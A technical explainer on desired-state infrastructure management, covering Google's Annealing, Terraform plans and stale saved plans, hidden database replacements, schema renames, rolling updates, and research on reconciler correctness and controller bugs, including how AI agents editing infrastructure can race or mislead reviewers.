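Engineers write the intent indirectly, by editing "sources of truth", usually configuration files under version control, which programs called generators expand into detailed descriptions. Palatin and Beyer illustrate this with an invented web service that serves Shakespeare. Its engineers list the clusters it should run in, and a generator produces two descriptions for each cluster, one for the program and one for the load balancer, so a list of ten clusters yields twenty descriptions. Validators then test whether the descriptions are consistent with one another and, in some cases, with outside databases. Prodspec stores the result as a numbered snapshot that can't change, so the component that checks whether a change is safe and the component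 that carries it out work from the same data. A person approves the short list, but Annealing enforces what the generators produce from it.

Annealing handles each described item separately. It picks the snapshot to use, compares the item with production, asks a set of checks whether it may act now, and makes the change if all of them agree. A failed check delays the change rather than rejecting it, and Annealing tries again later. The checks include these:

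- **Calendar:** no changes at weekends or on holidays.
- **Monitoring:** no changes while an alert is active or the system is overloaded.
- **Capacity:** no change that would reduce capacity below the highest recent use.
- **Dependencies:** changes that affect one another happen in a safe order.

The capacity check addresses a weakness in the shop's pull request, which would have cut the service to six copies even after a colleague had raised it to eight. If customers had recently needed seven copies, a check like Google's would have held back the reduction, even if the reviewer hadn't foreseen the colleague's change.

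The dependency check determines the order of changes, which a command's author works out by hand. To shrink a service in one cluster, an engineer can lower the figures for the program and the load balancer in a single edit, and the reviewer approves only those two numbers. Cutting the program first would leave too few copies for the incoming requests, so Annealing waits until the load balancer sends less traffic before it removes the copies.

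For larger changes, another component, Strategist, updates a few items at a time and checks the service's health before continuing. It may compare error rates with a fixed limit, such as two per cent, or with past values and unchanged parts of the system. If the results are bad, it stops the rollout, and a rollback may follow. Someone can therefore approve "version 2 everywhere" and end up with version 2 in only one cluster.

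People usually approve changes to the intent, and Google tries to avoid asking them again when Annealing carries the changes out. In Google's experience, a second approval rarely adds anything useful, and frequent requests make approvers less attentive. Google keeps the second approval for particularly critical changes, such as deleting data. In Google's interview, Palatin says it can also help engineers trust a new system. After a few weeks of approving everything, they tend to ask for a program to click the approval button for them, and he then removes the button. If they have to correct something each time, the automation needs more work.

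This account comes from people who built or documented the system, and they publish no count of outages before and after. Their argument against a second approval also depends on checks that Google took years to develop. An organization that has a reconciler but no capacity or health checks can't assume that it can also do without its reviewers.

Google reported several difficulties with this approach. An early version of Annealing compared all items, pushed the changes that were ready, and waited for every push to finish before starting again. This made its decisions easy to follow, but one slow change could delay the others for hours. Batch jobs, which run once and finish, are hard to describe as a desired state, as are rollouts that last weeks and deliberately keep several versions running at once. Google never set out to convert everything, and still uses workflows for small systems,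 for changes with many odd steps, and where engineers care about the exact sequence.

Describing an existing service was also hard, because its operators had been making decisions that no document recorded. When a push failed, for example, a person would judge whether the cause was likely to be temporary and whether to try again. Palatin and Beyer think software is probably right about this more often than people are. They conclude that automation still has to be about ten times better than a person to satisfy its users, because it makes far more of these judgements and its errors are harder to trace.

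Debugging remains a weakness of desired-state systems. An engineer running a workflow starts a step and sees it fail, but when an engineer edits a desired-state file, the actions begin elsewhere, perhaps hours later and in an order that software chose. Users look at Annealing only when something has gone wrong, and then often don't know where to start. Palatin now considers the interface, which has to show what the automation is doing and why, the hardest part of the system to design.

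## Can the reviewer see the steps before they run?

When an engineer merges a change that specifies "six copies", software works out how to make it happen. A plan shows the resulting actions before they run, so the reviewer can read them alongside the desired state. These actions are still less detailed than commands, because a plan lists what would happen to each resource, and one entry such as "replace the database" may stand for many calls to the cloud provider's API.

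### How Terraform computes a plan

Besides the description files, Terraform uses a state file, its record of which real resources it manages and what it last knew about them. Without this record, Terraform couldn't tell that the entry `shop` in a file refers to one particular database at Amazon. It reaches the cloud through a provider, a plug-in that translates between Terraform and one company's API. Terraform then works in five steps:

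1. It reads the description files.
2. It refreshes its picture of the system by asking the provider for the current settings of every resource in the state file.
3. It compares those settings with the files.
4. It works out an order for the actions. If a server's description refers to the database's address, Terraform has to create the database before the server.
5. It prints the actions.

Some options can make a Terraform plan less complete. With `-refresh=false`, Terraform skips the second step, which saves time, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may be incomplete or wrong. With `-target`, Terraform plans for only the named resources and whatever they depend on. A reviewer who sees only the output needs to know which options the agent used.

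The printed plan marks each resource with a symbol and ends with a line of totals.

| Symbol | Action | Counted in the last line as |
|---|---|---|
| `+` | create | 1 to add |
| `~` | update in place | 1 to change |
| `-` | destroy | 1 to destroy |
| `-/+` | destroy, then create a replacement | 1 to add and 1 to destroy |

The totals alone can mislead, because "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy" could mean that Terraform will replace the shop's database, or that it will create a storage folder and remove an old test server. The printout also doesn't show the order from step four, and Terraform runs up to ten operations at once by default.

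### One line that replaces a database

Suppose the shop's database runs on Amazon RDS, a service that hosts databases. Its storage is unencrypted, and a security review asks for encryption. The agent opens a pull request that adds one line:

```diff
 resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
   engine            = "postgres"
   allocated_storage = 100
+  storage_encrypted = true
 }
```

This looks like flipping a switch. The plan, shortened, looks quite different:

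```
# aws_db_instance.shop must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
      ~ id                = "db-EXAMPLE" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

According to AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources*, customers can encrypt an RDS database only when they create it. The Terraform provider for AWS therefore labels this setting `ForceNew`, so changing it destroys the database and creates another. The new database would be encrypted but empty, and it would still satisfy the description, because the description didn't include the orders stored in the old database.

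A user on HashiCorp's forum described adding this line to an existing database, in *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*. Terraform planned to replace the database but stopped with an error because the user had set `prevent_destroy`. The same file contained `skip_final_snapshot = true`, which makes RDS delete a database without taking a final backup. Terraform leaves unchanged attributes out of the printed plan, so a reviewer could see the replacement but not the missing backup.

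The one-line edit doesn't specify any of the steps needed to keep the shop's orders. The shop has to take a snapshot of the database, make an encrypted copy of it and restore a new database from the copy. It also has to deal with orders that arrive in the meantime. AWS's *Encrypt an existing Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL DB instance* uses a replication task to move the data across.

The plan shows the replacement, but a person has to recognise it as a mistake. The personal blog tianpan.co (2026) makes this point about Terraform files written by language models, and describes another edit that looks harmless. If an agent renames the entry `shop` to `shop_db` without adding a `moved` block to record that both names refer to the same resource, Terraform plans to destroy the old database and create a new one.

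A replacement can also appear in the plan for an unrelated edit. In *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, a user reports that a minor change elsewhere produced a plan to destroy and re-create a database. The only possible cause the user found was that the file specified encryption, while the database came from an unencrypted snapshot. A plan covers every difference between the files and the system, including those that predate the pull request.

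It isn't known how often a small edit hides a replacement. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) used two language models to label the changes in 231,151 pull requests by people and agents. One label covered changes that destroy or replace a resource holding data, but the study reports that label as tentative because it had only three positive cases.

### Saved plans and stale plans

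By default, `terraform apply` computes a fresh plan, prints it and waits for approval. A team can instead save a plan to a file with `-out` and apply that file later. Terraform then makes the listed changes without prompting for approval, as HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains, so the review has to happen before anyone runs the command. The saved file isn't human-readable, but `terraform show` prints its contents in a readable form. The file also contains passwords and other sensitive values in plain text, even those that the printout hides, so teams need to restrict who can open it.

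Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state file has changed since the plan was created. According to a reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each state file has a lineage, an identifier that stays the same throughout its history, and a serial number that rises with each new version. The plan stores both values. When someone applies the plan, Terraform checks that both exactly match those in the latest state file.

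Suppose the agent saves a plan to take the web service from three copies to six when the state file's serial number is 41. If a colleague then uses Terraform to change the shop's mail server, the number rises to 42 and Terraform rejects the agent's plan, even though the web service hasn't changed. If the colleague instead sets the web service to eight copies by hand, the number stays at 41. Terraform then accepts the plan and cuts the service to six, because the check compares only Terraform's records, not the running system. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* presents applying a saved plan as a way to make exactly the approved changes even if the real infrastructure has changed. That is useful when the actions matter most, but it can be harmful when the reviewer cared about the result.

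Terraform also checks the versions of its plug-ins. Satish B (2026), in *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file) while terraform apply*, posted the error message from a pipeline whose saved plan and current configuration used different sets of dependencies. Terraform stopped and required a new plan.

After a rejection, someone has to review the new plan, ideally by comparing it with the old one. Terraform has no command for comparing plans. A reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests printing both as text and comparing the two files. Saving the text when Terraform first prints it is safer, because a user in *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)* found that Terraform would no longer display a plan once it had become stale.

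### From the pull request to the merge

Teams that work through pull requests usually attach a speculative plan, which shows what the change would do but cannot be applied. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, can compute one whenever someone opens a pull request. New commits make earlier plans out of date, and HashiCorp's *Speed up app delivery with automated cancellation of plan-only Terraform runs* describes a feature that cancels any outdated plans that are still unfinished.

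The plan in the pull request also goes out of date when somebody merges another change. In the following timeline, Terraform manages both the shop's web service and its database.

| Time | Event | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent opens a pull request to go from three copies to six | 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy |
| 10:30 | A reviewer reads this plan and approves the pull request | |
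| 11:00 | A colleague merges the line that turns on encryption | 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy |
| 11:05 | The colleague notices the replacement, cancels the run and starts preparing a safer migration, but leaves the line in the main version | |
| 11:30 | Someone merges the agent's pull request | 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy |

If the pipeline applies merged changes without confirmation, Terraform now deletes the database, even though the agent's reviewer approved only extra copies. If it requires confirmation, the person confirming can see the deletion if they read the new plan rather than rely on the one from 10:00.

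The outcome would also have been different if the team had saved a plan at 10:00 and tied the approval to it. The colleague's cancelled run didn't alter the state file, so Terraform would have accepted the saved plan and changed only the number of copies. If the colleague had let the run go ahead, Terraform would have rejected the saved plan as stale. A simpler precaution is a repository rule requiring every pull request to include the latest version of main before anyone can merge it. At 11:30, the agent would have had to update its branch, and the new speculative plan would have shown the deletion.

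### Previews in other tools

In a Kubernetes server-side dry run, the cluster's API server puts a request through its normal checks, fills in missing values and returns the result without storing it. `kubectl diff` uses this to show how the stored objects would change. It doesn't list the actions that follow, because the controllers determine them later. For example, changing one environment variable of the web service produces a one-line difference, but Kubernetes then replaces every running copy.

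Argo CD compares the live objects in the cluster with the descriptions it generates from the repository. With manual sync, a person can look at this comparison after the merge and before applying anything.

CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform, has change sets that are similar to saved plans, since a person creates one, inspects it and then executes it. AWS also documents what changing each setting requires, and for `StorageEncrypted` it lists "Replacement". Pulumi users describe infrastructure in ordinary programming languages, and Pulumi runs their program to compute a preview.

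| Preview | What it compares by default | What a reviewer sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform plan | The files with the refreshed state | Create, update, replace or destroy for each resource | Individual API calls |
| `kubectl diff` | The live objects with those the server would store | Changed fields | What the controllers do next |
| Argo CD diff | The live objects with the generated descriptions | Changed fields in each object | What the controllers do next |
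| CloudFormation change set | The new template with the previous one | Add, modify or remove, and whether a modification needs or may need a replacement | Manual changes to live resources |
| Pulumi preview | The program's output with Pulumi's own record | Create, update, replace or delete for each resource | Manual changes, unless the user asks for a refresh |

Suppose an edit changes the number of copies from three to six, but a colleague has already raised it to eight by hand. Terraform and `kubectl diff` would show "8 -> 6", while a CloudFormation change set or an unrefreshed Pulumi preview would show "3 -> 6". Two people can therefore approve the same edit to the same system while seeing different starting points.

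### Templates and rendered files

Many descriptions are templates with gaps, which a program such as Helm fills in with values for each cluster. The template may come from another team or company, in which case the pull request shows only a new version number. A one-line change from `version: 4.2.0` to `version: 4.3.0` may alter every object the template produces.

In *Can't push updates due to Cloudformation RDS template change*, a user of Convox, a service that deploys applications through CloudFormation, ran into this while releasing a small update to application code. The user reports that Convox's template had begun to set `StorageEncrypted` explicitly to false, a setting it had previously left out. The database was unencrypted before and after, but CloudFormation treated the edit as a replacement. The replacement was blocked only because the database had a custom name, and CloudFormation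 can't replace a resource with a custom name unless someone renames it. In *How can I encrypt an existing RDS PostgreSQL database*, a user turned encryption on deliberately and was blocked for the same reason, so the custom name happened to protect that database too.

Teams can avoid hidden changes of this kind by committing rendered files. A pipeline runs the template program and commits its full output, so reviewers see every changed field. The reconciler applies the approved output rather than the template, so later changes to the template or the program that fills it in have no effect until someone merges new output. The rendered files still describe a desired state, and they don't show whether the reconciler will delete objects removed from them.

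The drawback is that the list of changes can be very long. If the shop's template produces forty objects in each of twenty countries, a new version that adds one label to every object changes 800 lines. A reviewer will probably read a few and scroll past the rest, and could miss a line that removes the checkout page's memory limit. Grouping identical changes helps, as does reviewing one country's files in full and having a program confirm that the others changed in the same way.

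Agents also risk damaging long files when they edit them directly. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) tested how reliably language models apply a given change to Kubernetes files. A leading model made 97.6 per cent of its edits correctly, but in six of 83 tasks it succeeded on some runs and damaged the file on others, for instance by dropping a field. The paper recommends that the model name only the resource, the field and the new value, and that an ordinary program make the edit. For the shop, the agent would supply "web service, replicas, 6", and a reviewer would see one changed line and would not need to check the rest of the file for damage.

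### What a plan leaves out

Some values don't exist until the change runs. If Terraform creates a server and a firewall rule that admits its traffic, the plan shows the server's address as "(known after apply)", so a reviewer can't check which address the rule will admit. Terraform also hides values that the team has marked as sensitive. In an example from HashiCorp's tutorial, changing a secret key forces a replacement, and the plan shows the replacement but not the key.

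A value can also turn out differently from what the plan showed. In *Terraform reports an "inconsistent final plan" if a templatefile changes*, a user removed a server, which changed a generated file between planning and applying. Terraform stopped with an error. It doesn't undo completed actions when this happens, so the system may be left partway through the approved plan.

A plan covers only resources in the description files or the state file. If an engineer created a backup server by hand and added it to neither, the plan won't show it, even if the server relies on a network that Terraform is about to delete. If the whole state file is missing, Terraform treats everything in the description files as new, as happened at DataTalks.Club, an online learning community that lost its production system. HashiCorp also describes a case in which the provider's credentials couldn't read existing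 resources, so Terraform proposed to create them again.

A single entry in a plan can cover several steps that the provider carries out. For some database updates, such as a new engine version, the AWS provider can use what Amazon calls a blue/green deployment. It creates a second database, keeps the two in sync, switches customers to the new one and deletes the old one. HashiCorp's *RDS Blue/Green Deployments* (2023) explains that Terraform treats all this as one update and doesn't expose the deployment as a resource. A plan that reads "0 to destroy" can therefore include the deletion of a database server. The deletion is deliberate, and the method shortens an interruption of over fifteen minutes to typically less than one. But a reviewer would have to look outside the plan to learn when the switch happens or what becomes of the old server.

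Previews often don't show when a change will take effect, either. Pulumi's *aws.rds.Instance* (2025) explains that RDS may hold a change until the next maintenance window unless the user asks for it to be applied immediately. Until then, later previews show the change again because the database still has its old setting. A reviewer approving a change the day before a sale needs to know when it will take effect and whether it will interrupt the service. AWS's *Settings for DB instances* lists both for each kind of change.

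A plan also doesn't predict the load on the running service. Suppose each copy of the shop's web service opens 20 connections to a database that accepts at most 100. Three copies use 60 connections, and six would need 120. The plan accurately shows "3 -> 6" and "1 to change", but once five copies have taken all 100 connections, the sixth can't connect and the shop starts turning customers away.

Even a report of success doesn't prove that the changes happened as forecast. *RIVA* gives the example of a silent fault at the cloud provider that leaves a new server without its intended firewall settings, while Terraform reports success. HashiCorp found a bug in Terraform 1.1.0 and 1.1.1 themselves that made some runs skip the planned changes, report success and empty the state file.

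### Programs that read plans

Computing a plan is a useful test even before a person reads the plan. *TerraProbe* (2026) examined repairs that language models made to security faults in Terraform files. The repairs cleared the security scanner's original warning in 83.3 per cent of cases, but led to a successful plan in only 39.6 per cent. A reviewer who relied on the scanner would have accepted many files from which Terraform couldn't produce a plan. *TerraProbe* recommends accepting a repair only if it leads to a successful plan, and comparing that plan with the one from before the repair.

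An agent can use plans in the same way. According to InfoQ (2026), HashiCorp describes agents that write a configuration, compute a plan, look at the result and try again. HashiCorp wants agents to go through the same controls as everyone else, including programs that test each proposed change against the organisation's rules. It doesn't think engineers should supervise each action by hand.

Language models now summarise plans for reviewers too. env zero, which runs Terraform for its customers, offers summaries that highlight the most important changes and those that need a closer look. HashiCorp has released software that lets AI assistants read plans and explain them in plain language, and says this reduces the risk of misreading them. Scalr, which sells a service similar to env zero's, advises reviewers to check the plan itself for anything destructive, because a summary can omit the one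 attribute that makes a replacement dangerous.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often these summaries leave out a destructive change. The nearest figure comes from the simpler task of sorting drift alerts by severity, which Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo: tfdrift*, did with fixed rules in more than 150 Terraform workspaces. The filter removed 73 per cent of the alerts, but it also dropped 6 per cent of the changes that mattered for security. A language model summarising plans might do better or worse.

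A team can catch the replacement of its database without a summary. Terraform can export a plan as JSON, with a list of actions for each resource. For the shop's database, that list would be `["delete", "create"]`. A short program can check every plan for databases whose actions include "delete" and stop the pipeline until a person has looked at that entry.

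## What can go wrong between an approved desired state and the running system?

A reconciler stops acting once the system matches the approved description, whatever steps it took to get there. A reviewer can't ignore those steps, because they can leave traces that affect later changes or destroy data that the description doesn't mention, and because customers use the system during the change. People who ran large groups of servers were arguing about the traces long before GitOps.

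### Does the order of changes matter?

Traugott and Brown (2002), in *Why Order Matters*, distinguish three ways of managing machines and suggest a quick test for each.

| Method | What happens to the machines | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | They drift away from the intended configuration | The same change reaches running machines, new machines and machines that were switched off in different ways |
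| Convergence | A tool keeps correcting the files it manages and leaves the rest alone | Someone can say how many files the tool manages, typically a few hundred or fewer |
| Congruence | Each disk matches a complete description, apart from user data and logs | Staff could rebuild the oldest machine unattended by replaying its recorded changes |

A GitOps reconciler is convergent in this sense, because it corrects what the files describe and leaves everything else unchanged. Traugott and Brown's objection concerns what it leaves unchanged. Suppose the shop has two old servers that both match the approved description, but an engineer once installed a newer encryption library by hand on one of them. The next description requires a program version that works only with the older library, so the upgrade fails only on the server with the newer one. In the notation, s and s′ both belong to G, but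 the same later change produces different results from each. Nobody can tell in advance whether a leftover difference will matter, because that depends on changes nobody has written yet.

Describing more files helps only partly, because the tool runs on the machine it is changing. Traugott and Brown give the example of using Cfengine, a convergent tool, to upgrade itself. If the new configuration file arrives before the new program, the old program can't read it, and the tool that should repair the machine stops working. They also cite an analysis of Red Hat Linux packages, which found that installation order could matter even when the packages declared no dependency on each other.

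"Why Order Matters" concludes that making the same changes in the same order on two machines is the way to keep them behaving identically with the least effort, because of the time needed to test other orders. M changes can happen in M! orders, so eight changes have 40,320 possible orders, and testing them all at one hour each would take 4.6 years. A team has already tested the order in which it first made the changes and can repeat it.

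The factorial is a worst case, since no team would allow every order. In practice, engineers judge which changes are independent and let only those happen in any order. Traugott and Brown reply that these judgements are sometimes wrong and that the comparison should include the cost of the errors. They admit they haven't proved their claim mathematically. Their evidence is their own experience with many thousands of machines, and they calculated the savings in their graph rather than measuring them. They also developed the only tool in production use that they recognise as designed for congruence.

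In *Testable System Administration*, Mark Burgess, who created Cfengine, defends convergence, the principle that each change should work from whatever state the system is in. He compares it to a satellite navigation device, which needs the destination and can compute a new route when a road is closed, whereas a list of directions is useless after the first wrong turn. For example, to add a feature to a web server and remove an insecure one, an engineer can require that the list of modules include the first and exclude the second, without knowing what else is in the settings file or who maintains it.

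Burgess (2000), in *On the theory of system administration*, writes that an incomplete policy determines only part of the system's state. Even a complete policy defines an ideal only on average, because users keep changing the system. Like Burgess, Traugott and Brown accept that unmanaged content exists. They see it as a source of later failures, while Burgess thinks it takes less effort to work around what you don't know than to try to know it all.

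Burgess's argument that order stops mattering depends on each change happening without affecting the others, and he acknowledges that no actual operating system is built that way. His main example is software packages, which bundle many changes together. The Puppet description that specified Go without Perl failed for this reason. He points out that millions of computers run Cfengine, which shows that the approximation is useful, but not that those computers are identical.

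### Systems rebuilt from images

Much of this dispute concerned machines that engineers modified for years. Kubernetes usually starts each copy of a program from an image, a file that contains the program and the libraries it needs. To upgrade the program, Kubernetes starts new copies from a new image and removes the old ones. Any library that someone installed by hand in an old copy disappears with that copy.

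Traugott and Brown exempt this case from their argument. A complete copy of a disk is a complete description of it, and a tool that installs the copy from outside isn't modifying the system it runs on. The order of changes still matters while a team builds the image, but the team builds it once, and every copy starts from the tested result. Burgess's claim that the starting point is unimportant also holds here because the machine is wiped first, although he criticizes that approach, comparing it to tearing down a building to change a lightbulb.

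Neither argument applies to things a team can't throw away. The shop's database keeps its contents from one version to the next. Its cloud network may have settings that were made before anyone wrote a description. The cluster also has its own software, and if Flux installs a new version of Flux, the shop has the same circular problem as the engineers who upgraded Cfengine. A reviewer therefore has to consider the history of the shop's database, but can mostly ignore the history of its web service.

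### A renamed column

The shop's database has a table of customers with a column called `surname`. To match the rest of the system, the agent changes the name to `last_name` in the file that describes the tables. A program compares the file with the database. It finds a column that the file doesn't mention and misses one that the file requires, so it proposes this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN surname;
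ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN last_name text;
```

The engineer who reviewed the file expected this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers RENAME COLUMN surname TO last_name;
```

| Route | Columns afterwards | Last name of the first customer |
|---|---|---|
| Rename | `id`, `last_name` | Okafor |
| Drop and add | `id`, `last_name` | empty |

Both routes end in G because the file describes the columns, not the names stored in them. A cleverer comparison of the old and new files wouldn't solve the problem. Another shop could have identical files but might want to erase the surnames it holds and ask customers for their names again, in which case it should drop the column. Neither file shows whether the change is a rename or a deletion, so a program has to guess or get that information from a person.

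The usual remedy is to write the transition down, for example by putting the rename command in a migration, a file of commands that changes a database from one version to the next. The team can review the migration with the new description, so the reviewer approves a command as well as a desired state. Some schema tools instead let the author record a column's earlier name in the description, or prompt the author to specify which change they meant.

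Terraform's `moved` block does the same for resources. When the agent renames the database's entry from `shop` to `shop_db`, it can add these lines:

```hcl
moved {
  from = aws_db_instance.shop
  to   = aws_db_instance.shop_db
}
```

Before computing the plan, Terraform looks for `shop` in its state file and treats the database recorded there as `shop_db`. The plan reports the move and, if nothing else has changed, lists nothing to add, change or destroy. The move changes only Terraform's record of the database, not the database itself at Amazon. The block can stay in the configuration file and has no effect once the move is complete.

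Even the correct rename can break the shop for a while, because the running copies of the web service still query `surname` and fail as soon as the column is renamed. It is safer for the team to add `last_name`, have the program write to both columns, copy the old values across, and switch the program to reading the new column. The team then drops `surname` once nothing uses it. If each step is a separate desired state, one edit becomes several pull requests, which the team has to merge one at a time.

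### While the change is under way

The shop now has six copies of its web service and merges a new version. By default, Kubernetes replaces the copies a few at a time in a rolling update. It allows up to 25 per cent of the copies to be unavailable, rounded down, and up to 25 per cent extra copies, rounded up. A quarter of six is 1.5, so one copy may be unavailable and two may be extra. At least five copies serve customers throughout the update, and at most eight exist, not counting those shutting down.

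The following table shows one possible course, in which each group of new copies becomes ready at the same moment.

| Moment | Old copies | New copies starting | New copies serving | Serving in total | Existing in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| One old copy removed, three new ones created | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| The three are ready | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
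| Three old copies removed, three new ones created | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| These three are ready | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| The last two old copies removed | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The minimum of five ready copies is only as reliable as the test for readiness. If the team hasn't defined a test, Kubernetes counts a copy as ready once it has started, even if it can't yet respond to customers.

The maximum can also cause problems. Each copy uses 20 database connections, so the six copies that run before and after the update exactly fit the limit, which the shop has raised to 120. During the update, eight copies may need 160 connections, so some of the new ones will fail to connect until old ones shut down. Someone who checked only the old and new states would miss this problem.

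A replacement that destroys the old copies before creating new ones is much worse, because the system goes from six copies to none and back to six. Kubernetes does this if the team chooses the `Recreate` strategy, which suits programs that can't run in two versions at once. Terraform also destroys first when it replaces a resource, unless the team sets `create_before_destroy`, which doesn't work if the old and new resources need the same unique name.

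A rolling update and `Recreate` reach the same approved end state, but a rolling update keeps the service available while `Recreate` takes it down for a few minutes. In Kubernetes, the strategy is set in the same manifest as the number of replicas. If the manifest omits the strategy, Kubernetes uses the default, and the reviewer sees nothing about it in the file.

### What a correct reconciler guarantees

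So far, the reconciler has done exactly what its designers intended. To say what "correct" means for such a program, Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil*, define a property called eventually stable reconciliation. They write d for a description and state the property in temporal logic, a notation for claims about what happens over time:

for every d: □( □ desired(d) → ◇□ matches(d) )

The symbol □ means "now and at every later time", and ◇ means "now or at some later time". The left side of the arrow is the assumption that d remains the desired state from some moment on. The right side is the conclusion that the system will eventually match d and keep matching it. The outer □ means that this guarantee holds from any moment, regardless of how many crashes and half-finished changes came before.

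This property sets no deadline, so a reconciler that brings the shop to six copies on the Sunday after the sale still satisfies it. If the team merges a new number every minute forever, the reconciler may never match any of them and still be correct. The proof also assumes that crashes and failed requests eventually stop, however many there are, and that other controllers eventually stop interfering.

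The property also does not restrict how the system reaches the desired state. The rolling update satisfies it, and so does the update that removes all six copies first. A program that drops the `surname` column would also satisfy it, provided that the new column is added and stays. A team that wants to rule out harmful intermediate states needs to state and prove a separate property about them.

Sun and colleagues set out to prove that a controller for RabbitMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs, never reduces the number of RabbitMQ copies, because removing copies can lose data. At first, they had Kubernetes reject any edit that lowered the number in a description. While attempting the proof, they found a case this missed. A user can delete a description that specifies five copies and then create a new one that specifies three. If Kubernetes hasn't yet cleaned up the old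 group, the controller finds it and cuts it from five to three. The check doesn't catch this because no edit lowered the number. The corrected controller waits until the old group is gone.

They proved eventual stability for three controllers. Each controller took about two and a half months of one person's work, including the programming, and the proofs were 4.5 to 7.4 times as long as the programs. They then ran 993 functional tests, which found one bug, and 854 tests with deliberate crashes, which found none. A proof covers only the properties that someone has stated, and it depends on an accurate model of Kubernetes. Most teams use controllers that nobody has proved correct.

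### Bugs in reconcilers

Several members of the same group had earlier described Sieve, a tool for testing existing controllers, in *Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2022). Sieve runs a controller through an ordinary task, such as enlarging a database's storage, and records every change in the cluster. It then repeats the task many times, each time with a carefully timed fault, and compares the results with the recording. Sieve found 46 new bugs in ten popular controllers for databases and similar programs. The developers had confirmed 35 of them and fixed 22 by publication.

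| What Sieve does to the controller | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes it between two updates | 11 | RabbitMQ's storage never grows to the requested size |
| Shows it an outdated view of the cluster | 19 | A controller deletes a live MongoDB database |
| Hides a short-lived change from it | 7 | Storage from a removed copy of a Cassandra database stays behind |
| Reveals the bug by chance | 9 | A controller creates copies for a ZooKeeper cluster that a user has deleted |

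The storage bug shows how an approved change can remain unfinished. To increase the storage from 10 to 15 gigabytes, the controller had to update two records, and only the second update made Kubernetes enlarge the storage. Sieve crashed the controller after the first update. When the controller restarted, it read 15 in the first record, treated the change as complete and did not update the second.

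In the MongoDB case, a user deletes a database and creates a new one with the same name. The controller then connects to a server with outdated information, which still shows the old database marked for deletion, and deletes the new database and its storage. The controller could have avoided this by checking the unique identifier that Kubernetes gives every object instead of the name. Reviewing the user's description could not have prevented the loss, because the description was correct.

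Sieve's results also show that checking only the end state can miss bugs. Sieve found 28 of the 46 bugs by comparing the final state with the fault to the final state without it. It found another 17 only because it also counted how often the controller had created and deleted each object, and the last one appeared in an error log. In one of the 17, a controller wrongly deleted and then recreated the program that directs requests to a database. The final state was correct, but customers couldn't reach the database in between. In another, a controller failed to restart a program after its settings changed. Every object in the cluster looked right, but the program kept running with its old settings.

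These figures show that such failures can happen, but they don't measure how often, because Sieve deliberately triggers faults at the worst possible moment. For one bug, the crash had to occur in a window of about 0.7 milliseconds during a task that took more than seven minutes. The damage can still be serious. Sun and colleagues list outages as a consequence of 12 bugs and data loss as a consequence of eight.

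Acto, a related tool from 2023, generates many desired states for a controller and checks how the controller handles them, instead of varying the circumstances. According to *Anvil*, Sieve and Acto together found 70 bugs in 16 controllers that prevented the system from ever reaching the desired state. These were 69 per cent of all the bugs the two tools found. A proof of eventual stability would have ruled out those 70, but not necessarily the rest.

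More recent work suggests that these bugs are hard to fix as well as to find. *Garen* (2026) analyses 51 bugs in Kubernetes controllers that arise from inconsistent views of the cluster. Many remain unresolved, and developers often reject proposed fixes because they would slow the controller down or break existing uses. *Garen* proposes making each round of reconciliation atomic, so that its changes take effect together or not at all. This should prevent failures like the storage bug, which depended on a crash between two changes.

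### When two writers disagree

Even when a reconciler works perfectly, something else that changes the same system can undo its changes. In 2002, Traugott and Brown listed two independent automatic agents on one machine among the causes of divergence.

This can happen at the shop even without an AI agent. The Kubernetes autoscaler changes the number of copies according to load. If the approved file sets the number at six and the autoscaler raises it to nine during a rush, Flux returns it to six at its next check, and the autoscaler raises it again. The usual solution is to leave the number out of the file. The reviewer then approves the autoscaler's minimum and maximum instead of an exact number.

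Two approved descriptions can also conflict with each other. The official RabbitMQ controller could give the network services of two separate RabbitMQ clusters the same name, and Sun and colleagues initially copied its naming rule. The controller would endlessly reconfigure the service, alternating between the two clusters. Each description was reasonable, and a reviewer who saw only one of them couldn't have known about the conflict. *Kivi*, by Liu, Lim and colleagues, describes a tool that looks for such problems before they occur by checking every order in which controllers can act and events can happen in a model of the cluster.

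AI agents add more writers, and they tend to retry after an error. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents working on the same virtual machine. Agent A has to remove the machine permanently, while Agent B has to replace it by deleting it and creating a new one.

| Who deletes first | What follows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent B | A's deletion fails because the machine is gone. B creates the replacement. A tries again and deletes it | No machine, so B's task has failed |
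| Agent A | B's deletion fails. B sees that the machine is gone and creates a new one | A new machine, so A's task has failed |

A person may have approved each task for good reasons, but the outcome depends on a timing difference of perhaps a second. The error messages don't help much, because they show that an agent's request failed but not that another agent has an incompatible goal.

Unique identifiers would remove some of the danger, as in the MongoDB case. If A's command applied only to the original machine, its second attempt would fail instead of deleting the replacement, and the new machine would survive in either order. The outcome would be predictable, but nobody would have decided whether the shop should have the machine.

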